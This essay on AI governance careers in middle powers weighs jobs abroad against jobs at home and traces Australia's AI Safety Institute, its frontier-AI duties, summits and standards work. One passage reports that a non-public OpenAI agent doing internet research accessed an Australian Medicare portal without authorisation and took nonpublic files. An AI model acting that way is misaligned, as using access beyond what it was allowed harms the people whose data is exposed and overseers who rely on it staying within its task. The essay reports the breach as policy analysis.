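# Whether AI governance careers in middle-power countries can matter

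## How to compare a policy job at home with one in the United States or Britain

AI governance is the work of deciding which laws, institutions and international agreements should steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Civil servants, legislative staff, think-tank researchers, standards engineers and campaigners all do this work. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, are mostly in the United States and China. So a person in Canberra, Ottawa or Delhi who worries about what those models could do has to choose, usually early in a career, between working on policy at home and trying for a job in Washington, San Francisco or London.

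The countries such people come from are usually called "middle powers". Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, India and the Gulf states all fit. Some have good laboratories and large data centres, but none can match the US and China across all the technology that AI depends on. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from this limit.

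This section treats Britain as a destination, although Chatham House counts it as a middle power and RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* pairs it with Canada as one. An Australian or an Indian looking for work might move there because London has Google DeepMind and several of the field's research groups. A Londoner considering a job in Washington can make the same comparison with Britain as home.

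### The case for moving

The core argument for going to the United States is that a government can make a company test a model, or stop a shipment of chips, only if it has power over that company. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours builds its advice on this argument. In *AI policy in the US government*, it rates the federal government as likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world, since it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. 80,000 Hours adds that even a fairly junior post can matter, because politicians and agency heads defer to staff who know a subject, and turning an idea into a workable rule is often harder than having the idea. The drawbacks it lists are long hours, partisan jobs that disappear when the other side wins, and a real chance of making things worse. It generally advises against a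 low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion takes so long.

Being where policy is made matters for a second reason. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* says that policy work is driven by personal networks and by "policy windows", periods, often after a shock, when a government will adopt proposals it would otherwise ignore. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That is too little time to build a reputation, so officials consult people they already know. This is a good reason to be close to some government well before a crisis, but it doesn't by itself favour Washington, because windows also open in Canberra and Tokyo.

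AI policy jobs cluster in the United States and Britain. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* names fourteen think tanks, non-profits and government offices as good places to do research. Two of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are British. Nearly all the rest are American, including every government office and the one large funder.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has planned how it would divide its effort between countries if it had the money. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, assumes that 60% of the group's advertising spending would go to the US. The group would also hire about 18 full-time advocates to brief members of Congress and about six more for state legislatures. It would match its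 current British effort in every other G7 country and in the EU's institutions. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour guess that the remaining 40% of the advertising spending, spread over three other G7 countries, would achieve roughly as much success across those three as the 60% would in the US, mainly because advertising costs less there. The plan favours the US heavily, even though its writers think other countries are worth funding. Someone convinced that only Washington could start such a ban would favour the US even more.

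To people outside the United States and Britain, a job there can look like the only option. In *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country*, a forum user, lamparita (2026), noted that many influential jobs require US citizenship and asked whether people from Latin America would have to migrate to make a big impact. A Canadian wrote in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers* that they had seen only one path into the field, "a (highly competitive) job at an American organization", until they read Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, which calls for a turn towards national interests. These are two first-hand accounts, so they don't show how common the experience is.

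### The case for staying

According to 80,000 Hours, most US federal roles require citizenship, but many think tanks hire non-citizens and some congressional offices hire green card holders (permanent residents), though these jobs are even harder to get without citizenship. A newcomer is therefore least likely to find work in the US government, even though the government is the reason for moving. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans*, an anonymous guide from 2020, put the wait for US citizenship at roughly six to ten years. It added that Americans in this field commonly move in and out of government, so being able to work only outside it is a lasting handicap. Many of the relevant posts also require a security clearance.

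A foreign applicant first needs a visa. The main US visa for skilled workers is the H-1B, which requires an employer to sponsor the applicant. The US issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on certain new applications. Twenty states sued, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. In July a court refused to revive the charge. The administration then tried two other routes. One was a proposed regulation with a fee of $103,265, open for comment until 24 September, according to *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) from Bureaucracy Times, a small news blog. The other was to extend the original order for another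 year, which the president did that same month, as Jacob (2026) reported in *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*. Further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners accompanied the renewal, according to Anderson (2026) in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*.

A fee of that size would matter a great deal to a small think tank. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people in Congress, federal agencies and Washington think tanks, pays its junior fellows $75,000 a year, according to Wildeford's *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*. An employer paying that salary would spend more on the visa than on the first year's pay. Australians can apply for the E-3 visa and Canadians for TN status instead of the H-1B, so the dispute matters more to applicants from India, Japan or France. Any of these rules can change within months,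 so it makes sense to see an immigration lawyer before resigning from a job.

Britain is more open in some respects. According to the anonymous guide, in 2020 foreigners from elsewhere in Europe could join much of the civil service, though the intelligence agencies, the Diplomatic Service and the Foreign Office reserved posts for UK nationals. Naturalisation took about six years. Free movement between Britain and the EU ended when that year did, so the guide is a poor basis for planning now. Applicants need to check the current nationality rule for the post and the current visa terms.

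Someone who moves abroad also loses much of the local knowledge that makes them useful in policy, such as who drafts the minister's briefs, which committee chair cares about a subject, and how a budget bid gets through. The same guide observes that a strong network in Berlin helps far less with a job search in Washington than with one in Berlin. People who leave government may be unable to return in some countries, such as Germany, where a civil service career is meant to last a lifetime. Research skills are much easier to use abroad, and according to the guide, nationality matters little for research posts.

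The comparison also depends on counterfactual impact, which is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them, including what the next-best candidate would have done in the job. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on AI policy, made this its leading argument when Australia's new AI Safety Institute was hiring. It reasoned that the US and Britain have a well-established supply of candidates for such work while Australia has few, so the gap between a good applicant and the runner-up is probably wider in Australia. Consistent with this, 3,700 people applied for the 2026 AI safety policy fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A foreigner who wins a place like that may well displace an American who has the same concerns and doesn't need a visa. The Australian institute also hires only citizens, which favours home candidates.

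Good Ancestors was urging people to apply at the time, and it gave no data on how strong the other applicants were. The direction of its claim still seems right to me based on numbers alone.

 A thin field has costs too, such as fewer mentors and fewer colleagues to catch mistakes.

Lawmakers are easier to reach in a smaller capital. ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no earlier policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In Washington, with about one employee over five months, the group met 18 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Opposition may also be weaker. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* says that the work is harder from outside the main centres, but that advocates in the US face lobbyists with tens of millions of dollars. Neither point shows that persuading a Canadian MP affects what an AI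 lab in California does.

### Putting the two together

These considerations pull in different directions, and a simple product keeps them apart:

value of a path = chance of getting the role × influence of the role × advantage over the next-best candidate × years in it

Influence here means how much a capable person in the job shifts the outcome in a year. Advantage is the share of that shift that would be lost if the runner-up took the job instead, so an advantage of 0.1 means the runner-up would have achieved nine-tenths as much. The numbers in the table are invented only to show the arithmetic.

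| | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the role | 5% | 40% |
| Advantage over the next-best candidate | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Years in the role | 5 | 5 |
| Product, leaving out influence | 0.025 | 1 |

On these figures, moving is better only if the foreign role has more than 40 times the influence of the home role (1 ÷ 0.025). If the chance abroad is 20%, the threshold falls to 10. Both figures assume the same number of useful years in either country. If a long wait for immigration papers halves the useful years abroad, the thresholds double to 80 and 20. The wait matters most to people who expect the big decisions on AI within three to five years, since a US passport could easily arrive after those decisions.

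The calculation also assumes that a person who fails abroad ends up with nothing. Suppose instead that the person applies abroad first and, if rejected, applies at home with the same 40% chance and no time lost. Applying abroad then involves a loss only if it succeeds. In that case the person gives up a home prospect worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 times the home role's influence and gains 0.1 times the foreign role's, so the foreign role needs only twice the influence of the home role. If the failed attempt uses up a tenth of the working years at home, the foreign role needs nearly six times the influence. A large influence ratio is therefore needed to justify spending years on a foreign degree or in a visa queue, but not to justify simply sending applications.

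Nobody has measured that ratio. 80,000 Hours and the 2020 guide both judge American roles to be more influential, for sensible reasons, but neither gives a number that would show whether the ratio is closer to 3 or 300. The guide's author added that the comparison might reverse if hundreds of like-minded people went into US policy and very few into European policy. More applicants in Washington would lower a candidate's chance of getting a job there and their advantage over whoever would otherwise hold it, but the job's influence would stay much the same.

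The answer also depends on which outcome matters to the person. The US government clearly has more influence over development, the building and training of models. But the home government may well have more say than Washington over deployment, the release and use of models in its own hospitals, banks and ministries, so the ratio could fall below one. A home role that cannot affect the outcome has zero influence, and so no value, no matter how easy it is to get or how weak the other candidates are. Good Ancestors' point about thin talent pools therefore matters only if there is already reason to think the job can affect the outcome. Influence can also be negative, if a clumsy law discredits the next one.

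### Living in one place and working on another

Where a person lives and which government they try to influence are separate choices. A researcher in Melbourne can write about American export controls, and an Australian in London can write about Australian law. Visas and family ties matter for choosing where to live, and the influence ratio matters for choosing which government to try to influence.

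Research is the easiest work to do remotely. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* recommends technical governance research, on the technical questions that any AI regulation must answer, and says people can do it almost anywhere. It mentions a fellowship at MIRI, a US research institute, that allows remote work. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised an $18,000 research fellowship in 2026 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which could be done remotely, in Washington or in London. Wildeford listed US and European jobs at RAND, a large American research organisation, that were open to non-Americans. Remote work suits writing and analysis better than persuasion, which depends on meetings and on being known, and is harder with a twelve-hour time difference.

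Another option is to train abroad and come back. A year or two at a think tank in Washington or London can provide expertise and contacts that a small field at home cannot, and people who return then compete with fewer candidates. The risk is that their local knowledge becomes outdated. The 2020 guide lists dual citizenship and past work for another government among the things that can complicate an American security clearance. A few years in a ministry at home could therefore make it harder to join the US government later, whereas a few years at a university or think tank probably would not.

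People who have moved abroad can also work on their home country's policy by answering its consultations, briefing its visiting officials or applying for its posts. When the Australian institute was recruiting, campaigners held one information session timed for people in the US and another for people in Europe. For expatriates who hold their home country's passport, a job there may be the only government post in the field they can take without a visa.

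## Influencing national law and safety institutes: the Australian case

Whether a policy job in Canberra influences frontier AI depends on a chain of events. Someone makes a proposal, and a policy window opens while the right people are considering it. The government then creates an institution or passes a law. The law puts a duty on a developer whose engineers are mostly abroad, and the developer builds or releases its models differently as a result.

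This process can fail at any step. Ministers may ignore the proposal or use the opportunity for something else. The new institution may lack money or staff, and a promised bill may never pass. The company may leave the country, or it may comply by writing down what it already does. By November 2026 Australia had an institute and a plan for a law, but had not passed the law.

### How Good Ancestors works

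Good Ancestors works on the early part of this chain. In an appeal for donations on the funding site Manifund, it said that it devotes about 80% of its effort to AI safety. It looks for opportunities to influence policy, then adapts research from elsewhere to Australian conditions. Its submission on new cyber security law, *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, proposed two changes that required knowledge of the Australian statute: adding "AI crises" to an official memorandum that already mentioned terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires, and widening the legal definition of a critical data asset to include AI models.

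The charity also campaigns in public, which it calls its "outside game". It has recruited church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth organisations, and its chief executive, Greg Sadler, has testified to the Senate and appeared on television and radio. In its "inside game", the charity privately briefs advisers, officials and ministers. Its meetings with elected officials rose roughly tenfold over one year. Sadler spent 15 years in the Australian public service, including time working on cyber security and as a senior political adviser, which must help the charity get those meetings. The two kinds of work support each other, since officials told the charity that they had heard "similar" ideas from others.

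Good Ancestors lists among its results a change to the rules of a government fund to allow grants for work on global catastrophic risks, and specific recommendations in government reviews. It also says that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions, and that it can't share all its evidence publicly. This is understandable, since advisers might stop talking to an organisation that publicised their private conversations, but it means outsiders can't check some of the most important claims. The results it does name are evidence of access to government, but none of them is a rule that an AI company has to follow.

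### The campaign for an institute

Since 2023, Australian advocates had been calling for an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. In an August 2024 letter from Australians for AI Safety (2024), a campaign that Good Ancestors coordinates, experts warned that "too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong" and complained that Australia had yet to contribute to the global effort.

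The government seemed to be moving towards regulation anyway when it proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in September 2024, but by 2025 it favoured a light touch, as the law firm Lander & Rogers recounts in *Australian AI regulation*. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

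Good Ancestors kept asking for an institute and adapted its argument to the audience. It made an economic case to the Treasury. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) estimated that AI adoption could be worth A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year by 2030, and argued that an institute would speed adoption by easing public worry about safety. For the 2025 election, the campaign published a scorecard of the parties. When new ministers took over the industry portfolio, experts wrote to them asking for an institute and an AI Act, as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* reported. When ministers disagreed in public over new AI laws, the charity released an analysis of gaps in the existing ones. According to Good Ancestors' *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, the analysis concluded that both camps were partly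 right, because existing regulators could handle some risks if they had the resources, but general-purpose AI also needed new measures.

On 25 November 2025 the government announced the Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI), with A$29.9 million, reportedly over four years. The campaigners did not get their AI Act. In December the government was still committed to voluntary guidance, according to the Centre for Future Work's *Five work-related commitments the PM should include in his mandatory AI standards* (2026). In April the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still treated established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. An institute is much easier to win than a law because it costs little and doesn't require companies to do anything.

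In Australians for AI Safety's press release *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said that the institute would not have happened without the hundreds of people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. He had led the campaign, so he was hardly a neutral judge. The release also named other supporters, including the Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia. Australia had already promised to create an institute, as the campaign pointed out in its release about the election scorecard, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Pressure to keep that promise probably made the institute come sooner, but it is harder to argue that Australia would never have created one without it.

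### Money and staff

Spread over four years, A$29.9 million is about A$7.5 million a year. When Australia made its announcement, the British institute had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, the British budget was over 17 times as large. If an Australian evaluator costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, the whole Australian budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for compute, the chips and data centres needed to run the models they test.

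Late in 2025 Good Ancestors asked 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy what would attract them to the institute or put them off. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported the results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Strong international connections would attract them or people like them | 67.9% |
| The institute should cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms, such as bias and privacy | 58.2% |
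| It should focus on catastrophic risks | 30.6% |
| It should focus on broader harms | 11.2% |
| An overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker | 90% |
| Funding below A$10 million a year would be a deal-breaker | more than half |

The actual budget is a quarter below the level at which more than half of respondents said they would decline a role. However, Good Ancestors wanted a well-funded institute, and its survey asked about hypothetical jobs. Those are easy to turn down, and some of these people would surely accept a real offer. The percentages on the institute's focus also don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 139, so some respondents must have skipped that question. Still, the people most likely to refuse are those with good offers elsewhere, and a testing body needs some of them. Their absence means weaker competition for an applicant who doesn't mind the small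 budget.

The institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. In July Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, called it "a national testing capability" and gave the fullest public account of its work yet. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, questioned whether this would be enough to keep Australians safe and called for more ambition.

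### The Medicare breach and the November plan

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Standards for AI, with legislation expected early in 2027. This reversed two years of drift towards voluntary rules. His media release, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), dealt mostly with the power and water that large data centres use and the rights of artists whose work companies want to use for training. It mentioned safety requirements only in passing and named no duties for frontier developers. Consumer safety priorities followed on 20 July, including a "Digital Duty of Care" that would require companies to build in safety by design.

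By then an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, though the government didn't know it. On 18 June the agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing portal for data on the national health insurance scheme. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) describes a non-public OpenAI model that engaged in "mis-aligned activity" during an internet research task. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the agent entered public and nonpublic files. OpenAI told the government in September and apologised for the breach and its slow response. Albanese said the direct effects were minor but the incident was unacceptable. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it remains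 unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

The prime minister's department led a rapid review, with the AISI among the agencies taking part. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. But the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. Under recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Others concern options for criminal law, including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to prevent. The government has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested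 that national security was the reason.

On the same day Albanese announced something firmer, a regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Among other things, companies would have to:

- let independent evaluators examine their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour
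- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*

The AISI would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The size of the penalties is still undecided. The duties would come under the Standards for AI, but the government has set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for the people who would do the testing. The question is fair, because the institute has A$7.5 million a year and that budget was set before it had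 this job.

### How much the plan owes to advocacy

Australia had already turned towards mandatory rules when OpenAI reported the breach, as Albanese had announced the Standards about two months earlier. But the breach probably explains why the rules now cover frontier developers. Campaigners had wanted binding AI safety law since at least early 2025, and the scheme they got in July was mostly about electricity, water and copyright. Four months later, after this one embarrassing incident, the government promised a regulator.

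The origin of the six duties is less clear. Before the 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety had argued for independent testing and statutory duties, and the November plan contains both. Less than ten months before the breach, Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Home Affairs department, urged the government to address AI risks in its cyber security strategy. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, manage serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Officials could have taken most of the six duties from there without reading any local submission. Incident reporting is also an obvious response to a three-month silence, and the review's terms of reference show that Australia was already involved in international work on common reporting standards.

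The case that advocacy mattered is stronger for the institute. The AISI opened 16 days before the breach, so it could help with the review, and ministers could give it the job of assessing models. Without it, they would have needed to set up a testing body as well as a regulator, or to rely on outside evaluators. If campaigners brought the institute forward by even a year, they affected what the government could offer in November.

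This fits Leicht's argument, based on the German case, that the main value of AI policy work in a middle power is being ready for an external shock. On this view, people can use years without a new law to draft workable proposals and earn officials' trust, so that a government suddenly looking for an answer finds a good one. The Australian plan suggests some preparation because it went beyond the incident. A narrow response to the breach would have dealt with hacking and late notification, but the government also proposed independent evaluation and the management of serious risks.

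Readiness is an uncertain basis for a career, though, because the shock may come after a person has left the job or concern a risk they never worked on. It is also hard to tell afterwards who was responsible. No public document shows which submission or briefing, if any, shaped the six duties, though Good Ancestors' private evidence might settle part of the question. Judging from the public evidence, the breach was the main reason for the duties and their timing, while advocates deserve some credit for the institute and perhaps a little for the content of the duties.

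### Whether the duties would bind an American developer

Another of Leicht's objections applies to the whole November plan. The duties are a market-entry rule, a national law that foreign developers must satisfy before selling or operating in a country. Leicht argues that such rules no longer bind US developers, citing the EU AI Act as an example. If he is right about the EU, which has some 450 million people, Australia, with fewer than 30 million, has little chance of binding them.

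The Act's record so far is mixed. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission could fine the developers of these models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, and Meta refused. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which supports Leicht's view that Europe is losing its nerve. But the proposal did not change the date for fining developers of general-purpose models, and the rules for those models are the ones most similar to Australia's plan. Most of the leading American developers had agreed to follow these rules a year before the Commission could fine them. The Commission has had that power for only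 four months, so it is too early to know how a confrontation with a developer would end.

Australia has shown that it is willing to impose rules on large US companies, at least for the service they offer to Australians. It appointed an eSafety Commissioner in 2015, and since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on under-16s holding accounts on popular social media platforms, most of them American. But platforms can comply with the ban without changing anything for teenagers in other countries. A rule about how a company trains its models would affect its product everywhere, so the company would have more reason to fight it.

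There is little evidence of how Washington or AI developers have reacted to the November plan. The ABC News story mentioned no objection from either, and the only company response it included was OpenAI's apology from September. Companies may be waiting to see the bill, since neither the penalties nor the details of the duties are settled.

Australia's small market limits how much its laws can change what AI companies do, and better drafting can't entirely remove that limit. A company will accept a cheap duty to keep its Australian customers, but a duty is often cheap because the company already does the same thing for Britain or the EU. A duty expensive enough to change how it trains a model, or to delay a release worldwide, might cost more than the Australian market is worth. That leaves a fairly narrow range of duties that companies would obey and that would change what they do.

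Incident reporting probably falls within that range. It costs little, and under a strict deadline Australian officials might have learned of the Medicare breach weeks or months earlier, provided that OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Independent evaluation could matter too, if the AISI finds a problem that other testers missed and the developer fixes it for everyone. Work done in Canberra would then change the model itself, but this requires good evaluators and access to the model before release.

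What the law covers will depend on how the government writes the bill. The model that entered the Medicare portal was not public, so a law covering only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it. The announced duties cover development as well as deployment and apply to any frontier company operating in the country, so they might cover such a model. Officials in Canberra will have to define that scope in terms that can withstand a company's legal challenge.

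## Influencing other countries through summits, standards bodies and coalitions

Australia's market is too small for the country to demand much of American developers through its own laws, so its officials, like those in Canada and Japan, also try to work through other governments. They can help write a declaration that the US and China sign, or a technical standard that companies follow. They can also run tests that several countries trust, or join a pact that penalises countries outside it. One well-placed person can have a surprising amount of influence over these texts and tests. However, the texts and tests may not require the US, China or a developer to do anything differently.

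### Summits

The country that hosts an AI summit largely sets its agenda. At Bletchley Park in 2023, Britain got the US, China and others to acknowledge risks that included losing control of AI. Developers made safety-testing commitments at Seoul in 2024, but President Macron dropped the safety focus in Paris in 2025, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around seven themes, including trustworthy AI. To chair the working group on that theme, it chose Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who had led the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. He described the group's work in an interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). Its co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan, and its members were countries and international organisations,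 with no companies. The first draft of its guidance note borrowed principles from the Indian guidelines. The co-chairs discussed wording and mechanisms but never disagreed about substance, and 22 countries endorsed the result. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address, without prescribing how. Ravindran said that almost none of the 22 would have supported a prescriptive version.

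An academic with the right appointment carried ideas from a national document into an international one. People outside the drafting had less room to influence the text. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of the main text sent to EU delegations on 10 February, already contained the final safety paragraph word for word, more than a week before leaders met. Anyone who wanted different wording had to reach the drafters before that draft went out.

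That paragraph is mild. It recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration never mentions frontier AI, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pointed out in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In a separate set of voluntary commitments, AI companies agreed to share anonymised information about how people use their products and to improve testing in more languages. Two companies declined to sign even those, according to Ravindran. The Seoul commitments had been much stronger. Companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But several of those companies have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised, IAPS found.

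Ravindran rejects the charge that India sidelined safety. He says that opening with existential risk would have been wrong in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. That is a fair reason for a different agenda. He also says that more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters, but because that figure includes events on access, it doesn't show how much attention severe risks received.

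*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the US and China, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. India held the text back for a day to collect more signatures, according to the Oman Observer. The US had refused to sign in Paris, and the head of its delegation said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the US signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. It may equally show that a text with no concrete commitments is easy to sign.

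Like India before it, Switzerland will host an AI summit. It will take place in Geneva in June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities is the trustworthy and responsible development and use of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will be responsible for carrying out the summit's aims. For the next few months, a Swiss official on her team will probably have more influence over what governments say about frontier AI than most officials in larger middle powers.

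Advocates can still use a summit text to hold their own government to its commitments, as Australian campaigners did with their government's promise at Seoul of a safety institute. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, argues that middle powers' international declarations are hollow unless they also enforce rules at home, and criticizes Canada for going to New Delhi without a functioning AI law.

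### Standards bodies

Technical standards get much less publicity than summits, and outsiders can join the work more easily. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Standards Australia or the Standards Council of Canada. Each body nominates experts to the international working groups that write the standards, and runs a committee of volunteers from companies, universities and government that decides the country's comments and votes.

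Each participating country has one vote on a draft international standard, so Australia's counts as much as China's. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Experts settle most of the content before the vote, and one who attends every meeting and brings usable wording can shape a clause. The experts are volunteers who usually need an employer to pay for their time, which favours large technology companies.

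ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but governments can give them force by referring to them in law or by refusing to buy software from companies that don't meet them. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and European standards bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on suitable international standards where they exist. An American developer might therefore have to meet a standard to sell to European hospitals, even if the US government opposes that standard.

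The content of the standards is a bigger limitation. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what it documents. It does not limit how capable a model can be. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025 and, as the standard allows, went on building more capable models.

There appears to be no well-documented case of a middle-power delegation changing an AI standard in a way that affected frontier developers. Such a case could exist without leaving much public trace, because working drafts and comments mostly stay within the committees. The nearest example is a 2005 Standards Australia standard on how company boards should govern information technology, which became the basis of an international standard, ISO/IEC 38500, in 2008. ISO/IEC 38507 extended that approach to AI in 2022. Australian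 ideas did shape an AI standard, but its subject was board oversight, which no great power had much reason to contest.

### Testing and verification

A shared testing method could be applied to frontier models sooner than a formal standard. Government testing bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the US belong to a network formed in 2024 and formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. When it announced the network's best-practice document, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) noted that the network had dropped "safety" from its name.

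The joint work is technical. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. A second exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the same department, lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its subjects. Australia contributed to both exercises. Because the group is small, an engineer from Singapore or Canberra can propose a test that the British and American institutes later use on the newest models.

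American officials also want to shape these methods. The US institute hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), said the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there.

Testing a model before release also requires access to it, which Britain nearly lost in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the two developers might not give the British institute their new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but reversed that decision in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. Britain has the best-funded institute of any middle power, yet a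 request from Washington was enough to put its access in doubt. A similar request could also interrupt the joint safety evaluations that Anthropic's memorandum with Australia provides for.

Some Australians see a larger role for their country in checking whether other countries keep to an international agreement. *AI needs trust* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, uses the example of a treaty that caps the compute used to train a new model. No country would keep to the cap unless it could confirm that the others were doing so. A country with its own frontier developers would make a poor inspector, since it might go easy on them or use inspections to steal rivals' methods. Australia has no frontier developers, so it would not be tempted to do either.

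The article cites the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a precedent. The Geneva negotiations required consensus, and in 1996 India blocked the text. Australia then took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several, including the US and China, have never ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Australia's manoeuvre avoided a veto on the text, but it couldn't make any country accept the obligations. The work was still useful, because the monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

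Nuclear tests are also easier to monitor from abroad than AI training. An underground explosion sends seismic waves around the world, and a station in the Northern Territory can pick them up without the testing country's permission. Australia's location and large territory make it a good host for such stations. Training a model produces no comparable signal. Inspectors would probably need instruments inside the data centre, or at least detailed information about its power supply, so they would need the consent of the US or China.

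China has little reason to accept an Australian inspector, because Australia is a military ally of the US and a member of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, and suggests that Australia contribute to a multilateral body instead. Switzerland or Singapore might be easier for both sides to accept.

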